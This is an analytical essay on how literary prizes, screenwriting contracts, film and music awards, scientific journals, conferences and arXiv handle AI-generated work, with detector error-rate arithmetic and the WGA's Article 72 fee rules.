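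The experiment bears more directly on competitions for poems and short stories than on prizes for novels. A 450-word imitation needs no plot and uses a style that another writer invented, while prize juries usually say they are looking for an original voice, so the result does not prove that AI could win the Booker Prize. However, the experiment used models that are now well out of date, and a short story jury that reads anonymous entries can no longer assume that AI submissions will fail on merit.

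Readers without training have preferred AI writing for longer. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people poems by ten famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The participants correctly told human poems from AI ones 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated the AI poems higher on average. The researchers suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. This is a problem for prizes decided by public vote, but a jury of poets would probably not make the same mistake.

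Porter and Machery also told some participants that a person had written the poems and others that AI had. Participants who believed the poems were by AI rated them lower, regardless of who had written them. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans measured this effect on a larger scale, in 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing. Some were told that AI had produced the writing and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, and the researchers found no reliable way to remove the effect.

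Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin tested whether labeling a passage as human-written affects how people judge it. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one anecdote in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. They then asked 556 people to choose between Queneau's versions and GPT-4's, sometimes with the labels swapped. People were 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose a passage when it was labeled as human-written. AI models that judged the same passages showed a bias of 34.3 points, so replacing human judges with AI would increase the bias.

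If a prize honours the best text, marking an entry down because it is labelled as AI-written is an error, since the label doesn't change the words. Such a prize should collect declarations about AI use but keep them from the jury until it has voted. The first Nebula rule would have printed this information on the ballot, where even a 6 per cent penalty could decide a close category.

The same results need not show bias if a prize honours a person, just as it isn't bias to admire a marathon runner less after learning that she took a taxi for part of the course. SFWA said in its first announcement that the Nebulas honour writers and their work, "not the LLMs they employ". An organisation that means this can exclude AI-generated stories however good they are, but it should then stop describing its winners as the best stories of the year, because it has chosen not to consider them all.

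### What AI detectors can and cannot prove

AI detectors' reputation for unfairness comes largely from a 2023 Stanford study. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors classed 61 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, but they misclassified very few essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors of that period relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and second-language writers tend to use common words in common orders.

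Later tools are much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, at the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and one free one on nearly 2,000 human passages of several kinds and AI versions of them. Only Pangram kept its false-positive rate below 0.5 per cent while still catching most of the AI text. The company advertises a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000.

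Pangram's results on the Commonwealth Prize are relevant to the complaint about bias because the winners come from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific as well as from Canada and Europe. According to Scroll.in, a Pangram research scientist said that none of the winning stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. There were about 65 of these stories, from five regions over 13 years. That is reassuring, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human stories would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 65. The stories had also been online for years, so the company may have used some of them to train its software.

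Even a small error rate matters in a large competition. Suppose 1,000 people enter stories they wrote themselves and another 100 enter stories they got by prompting a chatbot. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing would flag about ten honest writers. If it also caught 97 of the 100 AI stories, roughly one flag in eleven would be false. At the Commonwealth Prize, with its 7,800 entries, the same error rate would put as many as 78 honest writers under suspicion in one year.

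The 97 per cent figure comes from the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which a leading detector flagged that share of the AI passages written from prompts but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. If the 100 cheats in the example had used fine-tuned models, the detector would have caught three of them and still accused ten honest writers, so ten of the 13 suspects would be innocent. Careful cheats who use these models would mostly escape detection, and they also have the best chance of winning.

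Organisers can reduce false accusations by testing only the finalists. With five winners and a 1 per cent error rate, there is about a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly flagging at least one. A false accusation would do far more damage to a winner than to an ordinary entrant, though, because the literary press would be watching. The errors also aren't spread evenly among writers. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly, and a second test with the same software won't clear them.

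Organisers who act on a score alone can hurt bystanders as well. In 2024 a poetry competition for migrant workers in Singapore recalled its entire list of eight winners after deciding, based partly on two online detectors, that three of the poems were AI-generated. A flag is a good reason to ask a writer for drafts and a conversation, which is roughly what the Caine Prize did after *The Atlantic* published its article, but it is too weak a basis for an announcement.

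Drafts may not remain good evidence of human authorship for long. An AI agent can already work on a story for three weeks, saving a new version every evening and including changes of mind and deleted paragraphs. The author would still have to discuss the story convincingly, but someone who has only read it carefully can do that too. Organisers could have finalists write under supervision, as in an exam, but many novelists would refuse, and the test would show that the others can write, not that they wrote the work they submitted.

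## Screenwriting contracts and the film and music awards

Prize juries have to determine who wrote a story and often can't. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers in the United States, avoided part of that problem in 2023 by bargaining over pay. Its agreement with the studios lets a company give a writer an AI-generated screenplay to revise but requires it to pay at least the minimum fee for an original screenplay.

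The Writers Guild of America (WGA) initially wanted the studios to accept that AI can't write or rewrite scripts, that AI text can't be source material, and that nobody may train AI on its members' work. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to the WGA's list of proposals and replies. After a 148-day strike, the studios conceded much of what the union wanted, but not the ban on training.

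### The 2023 agreement clause by clause

The AI terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which the Los Angeles Times printed in *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023). Clause A distinguishes generative AI from the "traditional AI" used in visual effects.

Under Clause B, neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a "writer", and nothing they produce can be "literary material", the contract's term for the written work it covers.

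Clause C protects a writer's pay and credit when a company gives the writer AI-generated text that nobody has published or exploited, and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose that AI produced the text. It can't treat the text as assigned material, which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material, which would count in deciding the credits. It also can't use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", which the contract reserves for whoever originated the story and which include publishing a book based on the script.

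The same clause covers writers who use AI themselves with the company's consent, and it treats the resulting script as literary material. The agreement therefore sets no minimum for how much of the script the writer must contribute. With the company's approval, a writer could apparently generate much of a screenplay with AI and still collect the full fee.

Under clause D, writers need the company's consent to use AI and must follow its policies. The company can refuse any use that might endanger its copyright. Copyright matters to studios because they own the scripts as works made for hire, as the screenwriter John August pointed out on the union's behalf soon after the strike. Under clause E, companies cannot require writers to write with a program such as ChatGPT, but they can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. Clause F leaves both sides free to argue in court about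 AI training. Clause G requires each company, if asked, to meet the union at least twice a year to discuss the company's use of AI.

Article 72 of the WGA deal makes AI drafts unattractive to employers who hire writers, but it does not expressly ban filming an AI-generated script that no writer has worked on. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* described a broader restriction, reporting that AI "cannot be used as a writer or to rewrite materials".

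### A studio's AI draft in a writer's hands

Suppose a studio is planning a $40 million film. An AI system generates a complete screenplay, and in December 2026 the studio hires a writer to revise it. The contract's first example covers this situation. The fees below come from the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) for films that cost at least $5 million.

| | A person wrote the draft | An AI system generated the draft |
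| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum fee for the revision | $46,152 | $126,899 |
| Effect of the draft on credit | It counts in the first writer's favour | None |
| Separated rights | The earlier draft may prevent the reviser from qualifying | The draft can't disqualify the reviser |
| Disclosure | Not required | The studio must disclose that AI produced it |

The larger fee consists of $103,822 for a screenplay and $23,077 because the studio supplied no assigned material. An AI draft doesn't legally count as assigned material, even if it is 110 pages long and the writer has a copy. The fee is $80,747 more than the writer would earn for revising a colleague's script.

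If the studio then hires a second writer to rewrite the first writer's version, that job pays the ordinary rewrite rate of $46,152. The first writer's version still counts when the credits are decided. Credited film writers receive 1.2 per cent of what the distributor earns from television and streaming, so they would share $120,000 if those sales brought in $10 million.

The same rule applies to television. A company that gives a writer an AI-generated story for an hour-long network drama must pay the writer at least $47,460, the minimum for a story and script, rather than $31,225, the minimum for a script alone.

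These rules keep studios from cutting writers' pay by generating every first draft with AI and hiring people only to fix the drafts. They work less well if the drafts become very good. A studio with an AI screenplay that needs a few days of polishing would have to pay a writer for an entire screenplay, and might use the script as it is instead. For now, studios have other reasons to involve a writer, including copyright and, since May 2026, the Oscar rules. In television, the union contract also protects writers more directly by setting minimum staff sizes for some writers' rooms.

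There are two other gaps. First, Clause C covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited, so a studio that bought the rights to an AI-generated novel already on sale could probably treat it as source material. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade the clause, but that promise doesn't cover a book that a stranger published for other reasons. Second, an outsider could submit a script and conceal that AI wrote it. The studio would believe it had a person's draft, and the reviser would get $46,152.

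### What changed in 2026

Members ratified a new agreement in April 2026 with 90.38 per cent in favour, according to the WGA's announcement (2026). It runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps all of Article 72. The union's main concern this time was its health fund, which was under strain from rising medical costs and a shortage of jobs.

The WGA's 2026 contract added one new duty to its AI terms. A company must notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts for money to an outside firm that will train a commercial AI system open to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", so writers have no right to a share of the proceeds. The duty doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system or licenses scripts to an affiliated company, and those cases may prove more important.

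The A.V. Club, in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, called the union's summary "fairly light" on AI. That criticism is fair, and it is more serious because the contract lasts four years. ChatGPT was less than a year old when the union won Article 72, and writers will have to work under nearly the same wording until 2030.

The agreement also created a higher minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. Article 72 would still require a studio to pay the full $126,899 for work on an AI draft, even if the studio called it a page-one rewrite.

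### The Grammys' low threshold

The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, introduced its AI rule in June 2023, as Michigan Public reported in *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023). The current version, in the Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), states that "Only human creators are eligible". It also requires the human authorship in an entry to be "meaningful and more than de minimis", and defines de minimis as "so minor as to merit disregard".

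The human contribution must also be relevant to the category, and nobody can receive a Grammy for the AI-generated part of a work. If a person writes a song and an AI voice sings it, the song can compete for a songwriting award but not for a performance award. If a singer records a song that an AI system composed, the reverse applies. The songwriting categories require a human to have written only the music or the lyrics, so a lyricist who used an AI-generated tune could win.

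The Academy treats samples in much the same way. A song built on an old bassline can win a songwriting award, but whoever wrote the bassline gets no share of it. The comparison makes the rule look less strange but also shows how permissive it is, since many hits would be unrecognisable without their samples.

Harvey Mason Jr., the Recording Academy's chief executive, told *Variety* that the award would not go to "someone who just prompted AI", according to MyJoyOnline. The Academy judges how much more than prompting a person has to do. It can demand information about any entry, disqualify one that lacks meaningful human authorship, and take back a Grammy if the entry broke the rules.

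### The Oscars' change of mind

In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, said that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination" (*Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, 2025). It told voters to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Voters could therefore mark a film down for using AI, but the rules did not disqualify films for using it.

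A year later the Academy adopted requirements for films released in 2026. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) states that screenplays "must be human-authored to be eligible" and limits acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The Academy may also ask film-makers how they used AI and what people contributed.

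NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) notes that the acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor" that its producers had promoted heavily. The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026) gives a less comfortable example, a posthumous AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer. Even if an actor agreed to such a performance beforehand, consent would meet only one of the rule's two requirements.

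The new rules still allow film-makers to use AI for visual effects, editing and sound, and the Academy compares AI with earlier technologies such as colour and computer-generated imagery. Binns and Thomas (2026) trace the rules to disputes in the 2025 awards season, when it emerged that *The Brutalist* had used AI to modify voices and *Emilia Pérez* had used it to clone them. An actor whose accent has been adjusted has still performed the role, so the new rule would probably not have disqualified the leads in *The Brutalist*. It is harder to say when a cloned singing voice stops being the actor's own performance.

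The Academy's announcement should define "human-authored" but does not, so it is unclear whether the lighthouse film's screenplay would qualify. Under the WGA's contract, the AI draft doesn't count, so the script would be treated as the writer's own work for pay, and the writer could receive sole writing credit. But the Academy is concerned with who actually wrote the screenplay, and the writer might be denied a nomination if most of the AI system's scenes and dialogue survived the revision.

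### A banned hit in Sweden

In January 2026 one of the most popular songs in Sweden was "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an artist called Jacub. It reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart and number 14 in Norway, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts*. MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* reported that listeners had streamed it more than five million times.

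Jacub had no social media profile, interviews or tour dates. *Sweden's biggest track of 2026 so far banned from charts* (Townsend, 2026) describes how an investigation by the journalist Emanuel Karlsten led to the discovery that a Danish music publisher had made Jacub's song with AI. The music industry body IFPI Sweden then excluded the song from Sverigetopplistan, the official chart, but Spotify kept it on its own chart.

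Fans could therefore still play the song, and its makers could still earn money from it. The makers lost an official ranking and the publicity that goes with one. Bandcamp, an online music shop, has gone further and banned AI-generated music, which also prevents sales there.

A chart has less reason than a prize to exclude AI. It is meant to show what people listen to, and a January chart that left out one of the country's most-played songs did that badly. Labelling the song as AI-generated would have given the public the same information without distorting the ranking. IFPI, though, represents record companies, which have an interest in keeping AI songs from competing with their artists for attention.

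One hit is weak evidence of how much AI music people choose to hear, and so is the number of AI-generated tracks, because a track can be on a streaming service without anyone playing it. But the Swedish case shows that an AI-generated song can now be popular enough to reach number one. It took a reporter to find out where that song came from.

### Contracts compared with award rules

A union contract has more force than an award rule because it binds employers whether or not they care about prestige. The union can take a company that breaks the agreement to arbitration. When writers dispute credits, a union committee decides who gets them, and the company has to accept its decision. The Academy can withhold an Oscar, but it can't make anyone pay a writer. A studio that doesn't expect an Oscar can ignore the Academy's rules, and few films have any chance of winning one.

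Award rules apply to people whom a contract doesn't cover. A foreign producer who has never dealt with the WGA must still submit a human-authored screenplay to compete for an Oscar. The WGA contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it gives no protection against a start-up that makes AI-generated films for the internet and hires no union writers.

The contract also depends on the union's bargaining power, which AI may reduce. Studios made concessions in 2023 partly because they couldn't make new scripted shows without writers. If they come to believe that AI systems can produce filmable scripts during a strike, the union will find it harder to keep Article 72 in 2030. An academy can keep its rules without leverage over studios, as long as its members still want to honour people.

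Producers can reasonably object that such rules burden tools they use every day. The Academy acknowledged that generative AI is widespread in film-making. An executive may use AI to summarise a script or tidy up notes for a writer, and the union's guide *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* tells members that companies must disclose AI-generated notes. That goes beyond the wording of clause C, which concerns text the writer must use as the basis for a script. To a producer who hears six pitches a day, AI transcription is just a way of taking notes, but the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises writers to refuse it when they pitch ideas, including on Zoom.

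The union replies that a transcript gives the company written material it hasn't paid for. It adds that the contract doesn't restrict most tools, including visual effects and plagiarism checkers, and lets writers use AI if they and their employers want to. The union is worried about studios "piling more work onto fewer writers", as Henerson (2026) puts it in the union's magazine. This reply is convincing about AI drafts, because a studio can disclose their origin in one sentence. It is weaker about notes, because AI features are now so common in office software that an executive may not know which sentences to disclose.

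John Rogers, a board member of the union's western branch, gave a different defence when he told LAist that "AI generated work is not creative work". That claim will be harder to maintain as AI scripts improve. The union doesn't need it, because writers' livelihoods are at risk whether or not the scripts are creative.

The contract protects the livelihoods of writers paid a flat fee better than those of writers paid by the week. A writer who uses AI to finish a screenplay in half the time still receives the flat fee of $126,899, but a film writer hired by the week, at a weekly minimum of $7,511, may get fewer weeks of work.

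## Authorship rules at scientific journals, conferences and preprint servers

Journals rarely pay scientists for their papers, so scientific authors have no minimum fee to defend, as screenwriters do. The byline matters because universities and funders look at publications when deciding whom to support, and because readers need to know whom to ask when a result looks wrong. Stokel-Walker (2023) reported in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a *Nature* news article, that at least four papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) had an AI system in the byline by late January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

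ChatGPT was one of twelve authors of a preprint about how well it answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. It also shared the byline of an editorial with the nursing researcher Siobhan O'Connor. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, listed it before himself as an author of an article about taking the drug rapamycin. The fourth paper was a study of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-3 as first author.

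Editors objected almost at once. Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told Stokel-Walker that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", which LLMs cannot bear. Holden Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, refused to list AI systems as authors and also banned AI-generated text. COPE, which advises journals on ethics, also rejected AI authorship in February 2023, and the medical editors' committee, ICMJE, followed in May. O'Connor's journal issued a correction that removed ChatGPT from the byline, and the team behind the exam study removed it from theirs before a journal published the paper.

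*Science* dropped its ban on AI-generated text in November 2023 and now lets authors use AI if they explain how. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

Leading scientific journals generally still bar AI from being listed as an author. Ganjavi and colleagues surveyed 100 of them in the *BMJ* in 2024 and found that 87 had rules on generative AI, of which 98 per cent barred AI authors. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement for its own journals, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its guidance in January and still does not allow AI authors.

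### The four criteria and who meets them

Medical journals have the most detailed definition of an author. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) requires everyone in the byline to meet four criteria. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to test whether poor sleep predicts high blood pressure in a public data set. The agent designs the study, runs the analysis and writes the paper, which the researcher reads and submits.

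| What each author must do | The AI agent | The researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute substantially to the design, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data | Meets it | Doubtful, since asking the question may not be enough |
| Draft the paper or revise it critically for important intellectual content | Meets it | Fails unless the researcher makes serious revisions |
| Approve the final version | Can produce the words, but has no standing to give approval | Meets it |
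| Agree to be accountable for the whole work and to see that questions about it are investigated and resolved | Fails | Meets it by agreeing |

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells journals to thank contributors who miss any of its authorship criteria in the acknowledgements instead of listing them as authors. If neither the AI system that wrote a paper nor the person who prompted it meets all the criteria, then on a strict reading the paper has no author, and no journal that follows the ICMJE's rules could publish it. Under American copyright law, a picture that someone made by typing a prompt into an image generator similarly has no author.

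Medical editors wrote their authorship criteria partly to stop people from signing work they had not done. Drug companies used to have professional writers draft papers and then find a senior academic to sign them. An AI policy that only requires a human to sign allows the same arrangement, with software doing the writing. In practice, a journal takes the researcher's word about who did what, so a researcher who describes an AI agent as a tool will probably be listed as the author.

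### Whether responsibility needs a person

The usual argument for the status rule is that an AI system can't answer for errors, sign a declaration or suffer a penalty. The point about errors has weakened since 2023, because current models can often repair a faulty proof or explain a strange result once shown the problem. But a journal also needs someone who still has the data and a duty to reply if a reader raises a question five years after publication, when the developer may have retired the model.

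Conflict-of-interest declarations matter in practice because a chatbot that writes a paper comparing chatbots has something very like a conflict of interest, which only a person or a company can declare.

Penalties are the hardest part of human authorship to replace. A scientist who invents data can lose a job, a grant and the trust of colleagues, and knowing this keeps many scientists careful. These penalties can't deter a model, which has no career to lose. A journal could refuse all papers written with a model that had fabricated results, but that would mostly punish the model's honest users.

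Springer's rules for authors, reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, state that LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". The reason Springer gives is accountability, which a model would not gain by writing better papers, although the word "currently" suggests that a better model might qualify one day.

One objection is that human co-authors often can't vouch for a whole paper either. In 2015 the two large detector teams at the particle physics laboratory CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, few of whom could have checked more than a small part of it. A worse case came in medicine in May 2020, when *The Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine in about 96,000 Covid-19 patients, using data from a company called Surgisphere. Three of the four authors had never seen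 the raw data, and the fourth ran the company.

Accountability mainly concerns what authors do after someone raises a doubt. The ICMJE expects authors to know which colleague was responsible for which part, to have confidence in those colleagues, and to make sure any problem is investigated. It does not expect every author to have verified every number. When other scientists questioned the Surgisphere data, the three outside authors commissioned an independent review. They retracted the paper within two weeks of publication, after the company refused to hand over the full data set. *The Lancet* then began requiring more than one author to have direct access to the data.

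This reply works, and it keeps AI systems from being listed as authors, but it doesn't require a person to have done the work. A cardiologist who can take responsibility for statistics that a colleague ran can also take responsibility for statistics that an AI agent ran, as long as there is some way to check them. Anyone who wants to keep the ICMJE's requirement of a substantial contribution needs another argument for it, such as fairness to scientists who compete for the same jobs.

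### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring AI authorship. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* describes it as the first venue to do so. The organisers argued that AI systems already did much of the work, and that researchers had a reason to hide or play down this contribution because almost every journal refused to credit it.

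The Agents4Science conference required AI agents to do most of the research and writing, but allowed people as co-authors. It excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by human authors. AI systems reviewed the papers, with people as additional reviewers. The organisers accepted 48 of more than 250 submissions. They published the rejected papers too, along with their review scores and a score for how autonomously the AI had worked.

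The papers' quality was uneven. One of the three prize-winning papers examined what happened after San Francisco cut towing fees for low-income drivers. Min Min Fong, an economist who worked on it, found that the AI kept giving the wrong date for the policy, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who reviewed some of the papers, thought them technically correct but neither interesting nor important. An expert quoted by Scimex complained that the AI often shifted from the specific question to a more common one, and that several studies used ChatGPT where another technique would have worked better.

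These complaints are about the AI systems of 2025. AI has since produced important work, including proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The conference is still a useful test of the policy, and the result was fairly encouraging. Teams that had to name an AI as first author did so, and reviewers knew how the work was produced when they judged it. But people who submit to a conference about AI authorship have no reason to hide it, so a cardiology journal that changed its rule might not get the same candour.

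Two companies submitted AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers. In early 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers generated entirely by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

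Sakana then reviewed the papers itself and reported citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook author instead of the two researchers who introduced it in 1997. It judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Workshops accept most submissions, so one success in three was a modest achievement.

The start-up Intology met a higher standard later that year, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper that the company credited largely to its AI system, Zochi. The byline lists Intology's staff, because the conference requires human authors, even though the company told the public that an AI had done the research. The Agents4Science organisers had complained about this distortion of the scientific record.

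### Disclosure that almost nobody makes

Journals that bar AI from the byline rely on authors to disclose its use elsewhere in the paper, and hardly any do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. Seventy per cent of the journals had a policy on AI, which usually required disclosure. The study also included a full-text search of 164,000 publications. Of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1 per cent) explicitly disclosed any use of AI.

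Actual use was much higher. Kobak and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, tracked word frequencies in 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delves", had become far more common than expected from earlier trends. They calculated from this excess that AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. If a similar share applied to He and Bu's papers, fewer than one AI user in a hundred declared it.

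That comparison is rough because the samples differ, and it probably exaggerates the dishonesty, since many policies exempt corrections to grammar and style. He and Bu found some of the fastest growth in countries where English is not the main language, which suggests that much of the AI use consists of polishing scientists' own sentences. Even so, it is hard to believe that only 76 papers in 75,000 used AI in ways that required a declaration.

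He and Bu also found that AI use grew about as fast at journals with a policy as at journals without one, and concluded that the policies had failed to restrain it. This is a little unfair, because a rule that permits AI use with disclosure isn't meant to reduce AI use. The policies' real failure was that they produced only 76 declarations.

Authors may disclose AI use more often when the journal asks them directly. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to declare AI use when they submit papers. When it ran the detector Pangram on its 2024 submissions, the tool flagged text in 23 per cent of abstracts. Fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI, which is poor compliance but far better than one in a hundred.

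Incentives explain most of this. A journal can seldom detect undisclosed AI use, so staying silent is safe, while an author who discloses it risks a reviewer who thinks less of AI-assisted work. In the experiments described earlier, readers gave lower ratings to creative writing labelled as AI-generated, and peer reviewers may well do the same. STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, has a promising remedy. Its committee suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if the authors used no AI, and requires reviewers to describe their own use. If every paper includes the paragraph, disclosure no longer singles anyone out, and authors who leave out an important use can't excuse it as an oversight.

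### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC 2027 goes further by requiring a video, which gives the committee something to judge besides the authors' word. The talk must last about 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the context, the main difficulties and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to present it and be visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but not to give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

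Unlike a literary jury investigating a suspected fraud, the committee need not object if an author passes simply by studying the work, because the rule is meant to ensure that authors understand it. Someone who starts with an AI-generated proof and studies it until the argument is clear has met that aim.

The video is still easy to game. A presenter can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is necessary. Ten minutes of live questions would reveal more than half an hour of uninterrupted explanation. But the committee would have to schedule well over a thousand live sessions, while recordings let reviewers watch only when they are suspicious. Splitting all 1,665 videos among the committee's 99 members would give each member about seven hours of viewing.

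The instructions don't require reviewers to watch the talk, but allow them to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk". The committee promises to ignore production quality, but a speaker who is nervous or working in a third language may seem not to understand a proof that he or she invented, and could lose to a fluent speaker who understands only half of his or her own paper.

STOC reviewed papers anonymously in 2026 but has since stopped. The committee argues that authors should stand behind their work, that it can more easily find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and that videos would reveal the authors anyway. Showing reviewers the names also increases favouritism. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested this at a computing conference in 2017 by showing authors' names to some reviewers and not others. Reviewers who saw the names had about 1.6 times the odds of recommending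 a paper if its author was famous, and papers from top universities had nearly the same advantage. This will hurt a student at an unknown college who has an excellent AI-assisted result more than it will hurt a professor.

Making every submission public should discourage people from sending in half-finished drafts, since colleagues will see them. It is also meant to remove the risk that reviewers will breach the authors' trust by pasting a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, since the paper is already online. The committee therefore lets reviewers use LLMs to check proofs and search earlier work, but expects them to form their own judgment.

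### Limits on the number of papers

Quotas protect the time of reviewers and moderators rather than test authorship. AI has so far increased the supply of papers much more than the time available to review and moderate them. STOC cites growth at other conferences to explain its committee's concern. In a year, submissions rose by 50 per cent at SODA, another theory conference, and by 66 per cent at ITCS. Submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years.

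STOC limited each author to five papers, but submissions still more than doubled, to slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. Such a limit restrains a few very productive people, but not the much larger number who would not have submitted anything before AI made it easy. The computer vision conference CVPR has tried to limit submissions from that group as well. It caps every author at 25 papers and now allows only one from authors who have never had work accepted at a recognised venue, unless they write with somebody who has.

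The CVPR rule is clever because people with a record of accepted papers can also review, so those who add to the reviewing workload must include someone who can share it. But the rule is also a barrier for newcomers, whose easiest way past it is to persuade an established researcher to join the byline. This encourages the gift authorship that the ICMJE's criteria were meant to prevent.

The largest quota is on arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints. Volunteers check submissions for basic suitability but do not review them. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Avasthi (2026) adds that each person may have only three submissions in progress at once, and that rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to face a practical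 limit on how fast they could produce independent papers, and moderators dealt with the rare person who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. October is normally much busier than September, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the author cap failed.

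| | September | October | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 20,569 | about 24,000 | about 17% |
| 2026, with the cap from 1 October | 40,363 | 42,152 | 4% |

If submissions had grown in October 2026 at the 2024 rate, arXiv would have received about 47,000. The cap may therefore have kept out about 5,000 papers, although this estimate is weak because it relies on only one earlier year. Some of those papers may just have been delayed until November.

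The cap of two papers a month applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can avoid it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after it began. Six colleagues can post twelve joint papers a month, while a mathematician who works alone can post only two, whether or not AI wrote them.

Avasthi objects to the approach because arXiv now lets the time of volunteer moderators determine how much science enters the record. In her view, research with AI agents is still human science, since people choose the questions and judge the results. She disclosed that Claude had organised her complaints into a first draft, which she then questioned and revised. Few of the papers in He and Bu's sample made a similar disclosure. Her objection is persuasive for a fast and careful researcher with six good results, but arXiv cannot identify that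 person without reading the papers, and it lacks the people to read them. It calls the cap a stopgap, and better AI tools for moderators would be a more sensible long-term solution than a fixed number.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Under arXiv's cap on submissions, one person would need 30 years to post that many. The manuscripts report progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its system, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

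OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the results as "produced by an internal frontier model", not as the work of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers. It did not need a journal's permission, so the status rule did not apply. An ordinary mathematics journal would have to refuse one of these manuscripts until a person agreed to sign as its author.

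Journals want authors to answer for errors in their work, and OpenAI had to do so soon after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on a construction from it. Human authors have often taken years to retract a paper, and some never do. On this evidence, a developer with a reputation to protect can answer for errors at least as well as a professor.

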